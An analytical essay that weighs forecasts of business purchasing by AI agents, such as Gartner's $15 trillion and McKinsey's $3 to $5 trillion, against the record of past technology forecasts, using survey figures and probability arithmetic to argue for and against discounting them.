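McKinsey's estimate of $3 trillion to $5 trillion by 2030 has a clearer definition, the sales that agents "orchestrate", but McKinsey called it an early estimate of what agents could handle. Topic Intelligence's marketing blog post *Attribution Without Chaos* listed it beside Gartner's $15 trillion with the claim that "these are not speculative forecasts". Most of the money would not be new spending. If a shopper buys a $90 coat through an agent instead of on the shop's website, the $90 counts towards McKinsey's total even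 though the shop has sold no more coats.

In April, Gartner (2026) made a forecast that mostly avoids both problems. It expects customers to spend $53 billion by 2030 on supply chain software that includes AI agents, and an analyst could check this by adding up suppliers' sales. Gartner also expects 60% of companies using such software to have adopted its agent features by 2030, and it gave a starting point of 5% in 2025. The spending forecast is still ambiguous, because if a supplier adds an agent to a program that already costs $1 million a year, the whole $1 million may count toward the $53 billion.

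### Plans, pilots and features

Gartner places AI agents at the peak of inflated expectations on its current chart. It reports in *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* that 17% of organisations have deployed agents and more than 60% expect to within two years. Gartner calls this the "most aggressive adoption curve" of any emerging technology in its survey, but most of that adoption is still planned.

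The 17% is also old. Gartner got it by surveying 2,501 executives in May and June 2025, but on 1 October 2026 was still giving it as the share that had deployed agents "today" (Gartner, 2026). The real share had probably risen by then. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), which reports McKinsey's yearly survey of companies, found that 40% of respondents from organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue were using agents beyond the pilot stage, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%.

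Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 managers of business software in the same two months of 2025, and 75% said they were piloting, deploying or had already deployed some form of agent. The inclusion of pilots probably explains most of the gap between 17% and 75%, although Gartner's sample also left out organisations with fewer than 250 employees. Only 15% were considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous agents, which need no human oversight, and their organisations are the most likely to let machines make purchases.

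McKinsey has also tested how well companies predict their own behaviour, which nobody seems to have done for the banks in IBM's survey. In 2025, 32% of its respondents expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce within a year. A year later, 14% reported that it had. Tinkoff and colleagues found the same pattern among 552 people who took part both times, so a change in who answered doesn't explain the shortfall. In 2026, the share expecting cuts rose to 39%. If the ratio of reported to expected cuts stays at 0.44, about 17% will report cuts in 2027.

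Counting features can mislead in the same way as counting plans. Gartner predicted in August 2025 that 40% of business applications would include agents for specific tasks by 2026, up from less than 5%. The starting figure and near date make the forecast easier to grade. But a software company can add an agent to its accounting program with one update, and the program will count even if no customer uses the agent. Connected devices had the same problem with "ghost" products whose connection nobody used.

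### Payment designs and sellers

Gartner's forecast that programmable money will give agents "economic agency" nearly repeats IBM's argument about blockchains. Gartner also expects stablecoins and tokenized bank deposits to become mainstream for businesses. But an agent can already pay with a saved card or through its owner's account with a supplier, much as advertising programs do. So purchases by agents could grow quickly even if programmable money fails. In McKinsey's forecast, Schumacher and colleagues avoid this error by expecting agents to use existing websites and payment systems.

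Many promoters of these forecasts have something to sell, including McKinsey, which advises retailers. That is a reason to check their definitions, but a poor guide to which AI forecasts will be too high. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, even though the superforecasters had no AI products to promote.

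Todd suggests that readers could have done well by assuming that anything the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months. He considers that a small error, and it is over six months, but a five-year forecast that slipped in the same proportion could take 15 years to come true.

### Multiplying the conditions

A forecast about agents usually depends on several things happening together. Before hospitals routinely let agents buy gloves without approval, at least five conditions probably have to hold:

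1. Agents compare offers reliably.
2. Suppliers publish prices and stock in a form that agents can read.
3. Managers trust agents with money.
4. Contracts settle who pays for a mistake.
5. Purchasing departments reorganise their work around agents.

Suppose each condition has a 70% chance of holding by the target date. If the conditions are independent, the chance that all five hold is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17.

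A forecaster could therefore be right to think every step likely and still be wrong to think the whole outcome likely.

These conditions are surely not independent, though. If agents become very reliable, managers will trust them more and suppliers will have a better reason to publish data for them. Suppose there is an even chance of a good period for agents, in which each condition has a 90% chance, and a bad one, in which each has a 50% chance. Each condition still has a 70% chance overall, but the chance of all five is now

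0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.31.

If the five conditions always held or failed together, the chance of all five holding would be 70%. It could fall below 17% if meeting one condition made another harder to meet, for example if very capable agents led governments to restrict what the agents may buy.

The result also depends on how finely someone divides the steps. Adding a sixth condition at 70% lowers it to 12% if the conditions are independent, so a sceptic can make it almost as low as they like by adding more. Some of the conditions may also be unnecessary. For example, a hospital that accepts small losses doesn't have to wait for contracts to settle who pays for them.

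The same arithmetic applies to shares of purchases, and it makes Gartner's forecast of 90% by 2028 look very hard to meet. If the five obstacles stop purchases independently of one another, about 98% of purchases must get past each one for 90% to get past all five. If the same purchases fail at every obstacle, 90% at each is enough. Either way, at most 10% of business purchases could still be waiting for suppliers, lawyers or managers in 2028.

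### The case for a discount

The argument for discounting forecasts about agents has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Forecasts of large quantities for connected devices and blockchains almost always proved too high.
2. Forecasts of purchases by AI agents belong to the same reference class.
3. The main cause of the earlier errors is still at work.
4. Nothing specific to AI agents outweighs the earlier record.
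5. Purchases by agents will therefore probably fall well short of the forecasts.

The record supports the first premise well, since none of the 32 numerical forecasts in the earlier sample came true in full and on time. The second is plausible because the new forecasts also give a large amount and a date, some come from the same firms, and they depend on thousands of companies changing how they work.

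The best support for the third premise comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They regard AI as transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects on society more than its capabilities will. Their example is medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. Business purchasing has similar but milder delays. An agent might find the cheapest gloves in seconds, but the hospital would still have to vet the supplier and agree a contract.

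Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose answers are easy to check and its performance on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced. Shopping involves both kinds of task. Software can easily check a price or a delivery date, but judging whether a supplier will still be dependable in two years is much harder.

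But their position doesn't justify discounting every forecast by the same amount. They criticise people who identify an obstacle and stop there, and in the medical example they ask how drug testing could become faster. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, had argued that AI's adoption lags decades behind its invention in work where mistakes are dangerous. Mistakes in most business purchases are less dangerous, so companies could hand purchasing over to AI agents sooner.

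Company surveys also suggest that organisations are changing slowly. Among McKinsey's respondents who used AI at work, 80% said it had made them more productive. But 37% of all respondents said it had added anything to their organisation's profit before interest and tax, about the same as in 2025. 6% attributed at least 5% of profit to AI and called its value significant. Nearly three quarters of this group said their organisations had fundamentally redesigned how they work, compared with a quarter of the others.

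This is consistent with reorganisation being the bottleneck, but well-run companies may be better at both. McKinsey also sells help with reorganising, and it gave a similar diagnosis when factories failed to move beyond pilots of connected devices. The 37% figure counts companies with any gain, whatever its size, so the total benefit may have changed even though the figure stayed flat.

Gartner's surveys found lower rates of success. In one from October, just 3% of organisations said they had met their productivity and savings goals (Moore, 2026). That month, Gibson (2026) reported that 13% of chief information officers had seen their organisations gain significant or transformational value from AI. The 3%, 13% and 37% are consistent, because a company can earn something from AI without meeting its own goals. Gibson also reported that only about one AI use in five succeeded, and that this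 rate had not improved as companies tried more of them.

Few companies seem to be preparing for faster change. 4% of technology leaders had plans to redesign jobs for work alongside agents, according to *CIOs unprepared for agentic workforce shift* (Torres, 2026). Some companies may not know whether AI is paying off, since Gartner found that about 11% of organisations did not know what their own function spent on it in 2025.

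### The case against a discount

The recent record of AI forecasts casts doubt on the second and fourth premises. In August 2025, Todd made two forecasts for the end of 2026, both more optimistic than most. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, but it reached 94% by September. He also predicted a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

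AI researchers seem to have made a much larger error. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median date for AI to solve a mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. There are seven of these problems, each with a $1 million prize. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026, which would make the median forecast about 28 years too late.

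Revenue forecasts were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually rapid progress, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

Applying the usual discount to these forecasts would have made them worse. Multiplying the superforecasters' $90 billion by 0.56, the typical ratio for connected devices, gives about $50 billion, half of what the companies were already earning by July. The superforecasters' figure was already too low. IDC's 2015 forecast for connected devices also predicted how much customers would pay, but it was too high, and spending in 2020 reached only 44% of it.

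Todd's evidence is somewhat weak because he graded his own predictions, and only five were formal forecasts that he could score. Three fell within his stated ranges and two were much too low. His forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high, although he had allowed for a lower figure. Bold forecasts can also be too high. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of their scenario's pace, and raised that estimate to 75% in July.

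AI agents also differ from earlier devices in ways that matter for shopping. A connected printer could only reorder ink from the seller its manufacturer had chosen. A current AI model can read offers from several sellers, weigh price against delivery time and explain its choice. Customers already pay for AI products on a large scale, while many companies selling connected products were still looking for a use that people would pay for.

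Executives may also underestimate how much their staff use agents. dselz (2026), in *Yes the hype may burst, the future though is agentic*, describes employees installing an agent program called OpenClaw without asking their IT departments. In less than a week, one security firm found staff using it at 22% of its client organisations. The writer agrees with Gartner that agents are at a peak of hype but doubts that a slump will follow. He says he isn't neutral, because he advises a company that installs OpenClaw for businesses.

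His best example is a Swiss building technology group that receives more than 300,000 service emails a year. In one part of that work, an agent now sorts the messages, looks up each case and drafts a reply. The group was using the agent daily four weeks after starting the project, much faster than the factories managed with connected devices. But a person still reads every draft before sending it.

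### Where the two sides part

Todd disagrees with Kapoor and colleagues less than their evidence suggests, because much of the apparent conflict disappears once forecasts about AI's capabilities are separated from forecasts about its economic effects. Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to improve rapidly, and Todd correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

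| Subject of the forecast | Record so far | Usual error |
|---|---|---|
| What AI can do | 94% on FrontierMath, against Todd's forecast of 32% | Too low |
| What AI companies earn | $100 billion a year by July 2026, against $90 billion expected by December | Too low |
| How much people use AI at work | AI helped with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, against about 4% expected, but companies reported fewer than half the job cuts they had expected | Mixed |
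| What agents spend without approval | No recent forecast has fallen due, and Gartner's 2015 forecast for 2020 has a ratio below 0.03 | Much too high, on thin evidence |

Success in the first two rows doesn't guarantee success in the last. A company that pays $1 million for AI help with programming adds $1 million to an AI company's revenue, but no agent has bought anything. Todd's evidence is a strong reason to expect that agents will be able to shop well, but a weaker reason to expect that people will stop approving the agents' purchases.

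The remaining disagreement is about why people insist on approving purchases. If the reason is that agents make mistakes, better models should remove the need fairly soon, but they will help less if somebody has to be accountable for the money. Share trading offers some support for each view. Firms stopped approving individual trades because software was faster and good enough, but they still set limits on it and pay for its errors.

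### Adjusting the $15 trillion forecast

The table adjusts Gartner's $15 trillion using five different records, taking the end of 2028 as the deadline.

| Record used | Ratio of outcome to forecast | Adjusted amount |
|---|---|---|
| 19 forecasts of connected devices and spending on them | 0.56, with the middle half from 0.43 to 0.80 | $8.4 trillion, or $6.5–12 trillion |
| Forecast that blockchains would hold a tenth of world GDP | 0.03 to 0.26 | $0.5–3.9 trillion |
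| Gartner's 2015 forecast of self-funded software agents | Below 0.03 | Under $0.5 trillion |
| Gartner's 2026 forecast for supply chain software | 0.25 to 0.42 | $3.7–6.3 trillion |
| Two recent forecasts of AI revenue | 1.1 to 1.7 | $17–26 trillion |

The supply chain row compares two Gartner forecasts. The first has adoption of agent features rising from 5% of companies in 2025 to 60% in 2030. That implies about 22% in 2028 if adoption grows by the same percentage each year, or 38% if it grows by the same number of percentage points. The second forecast is that agents will be involved in 90% of business buying in 2028. The two are hard to reconcile, though they could both be true if the adopters do most of the buying or if agents work mainly through other software.

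Applying the ratio from the AI revenue row mechanically can give impossible results. Gartner's forecast has agents handling 90% of business purchases, and multiplying that share by 1.7 gives 153%.

The ratio in the connected device row is probably too high to apply to agents, because those forecasts started from a large number of existing devices. Gartner's 2017 forecast of 20.4 billion devices in 2020 would have had a ratio of 0.31 even with no growth from the 6.4 billion Gartner counted in 2016. Only 38% of the predicted growth happened. Agents were starting from almost nothing in 2025, so that percentage is probably the better one to apply to the $15 trillion forecast, and it gives $5.7 trillion.

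The estimated chance of reaching the full amount varies just as widely, depending on which past forecasts it is based on. The record for connected devices and blockchains suggests 5% to 10%. Fye and colleagues found that nearly 40% of shorter-range technology forecasts succeeded, on a test that would still count a forecast about agents as correct if it came true about a year late. Someone who relied only on the recent AI revenue forecasts might put the chance above half.

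Which past record makes the best comparison depends on what "intermediated" means. If it covers only purchases that no person approves, the closest comparisons are blockchains and self-funded software, which also started from almost nothing and needed people to give up control. In that case, a total below $1 trillion seems likely, and the chance of $15 trillion looks well under 5%. If it also covers purchases where an agent only compares suppliers, several trillion dollars is plausible, and the chance of $15 trillion might be 10% to 20%. Companies could meet that looser definition by using a feature in software they already own, and AI models are already good enough for much of the work.
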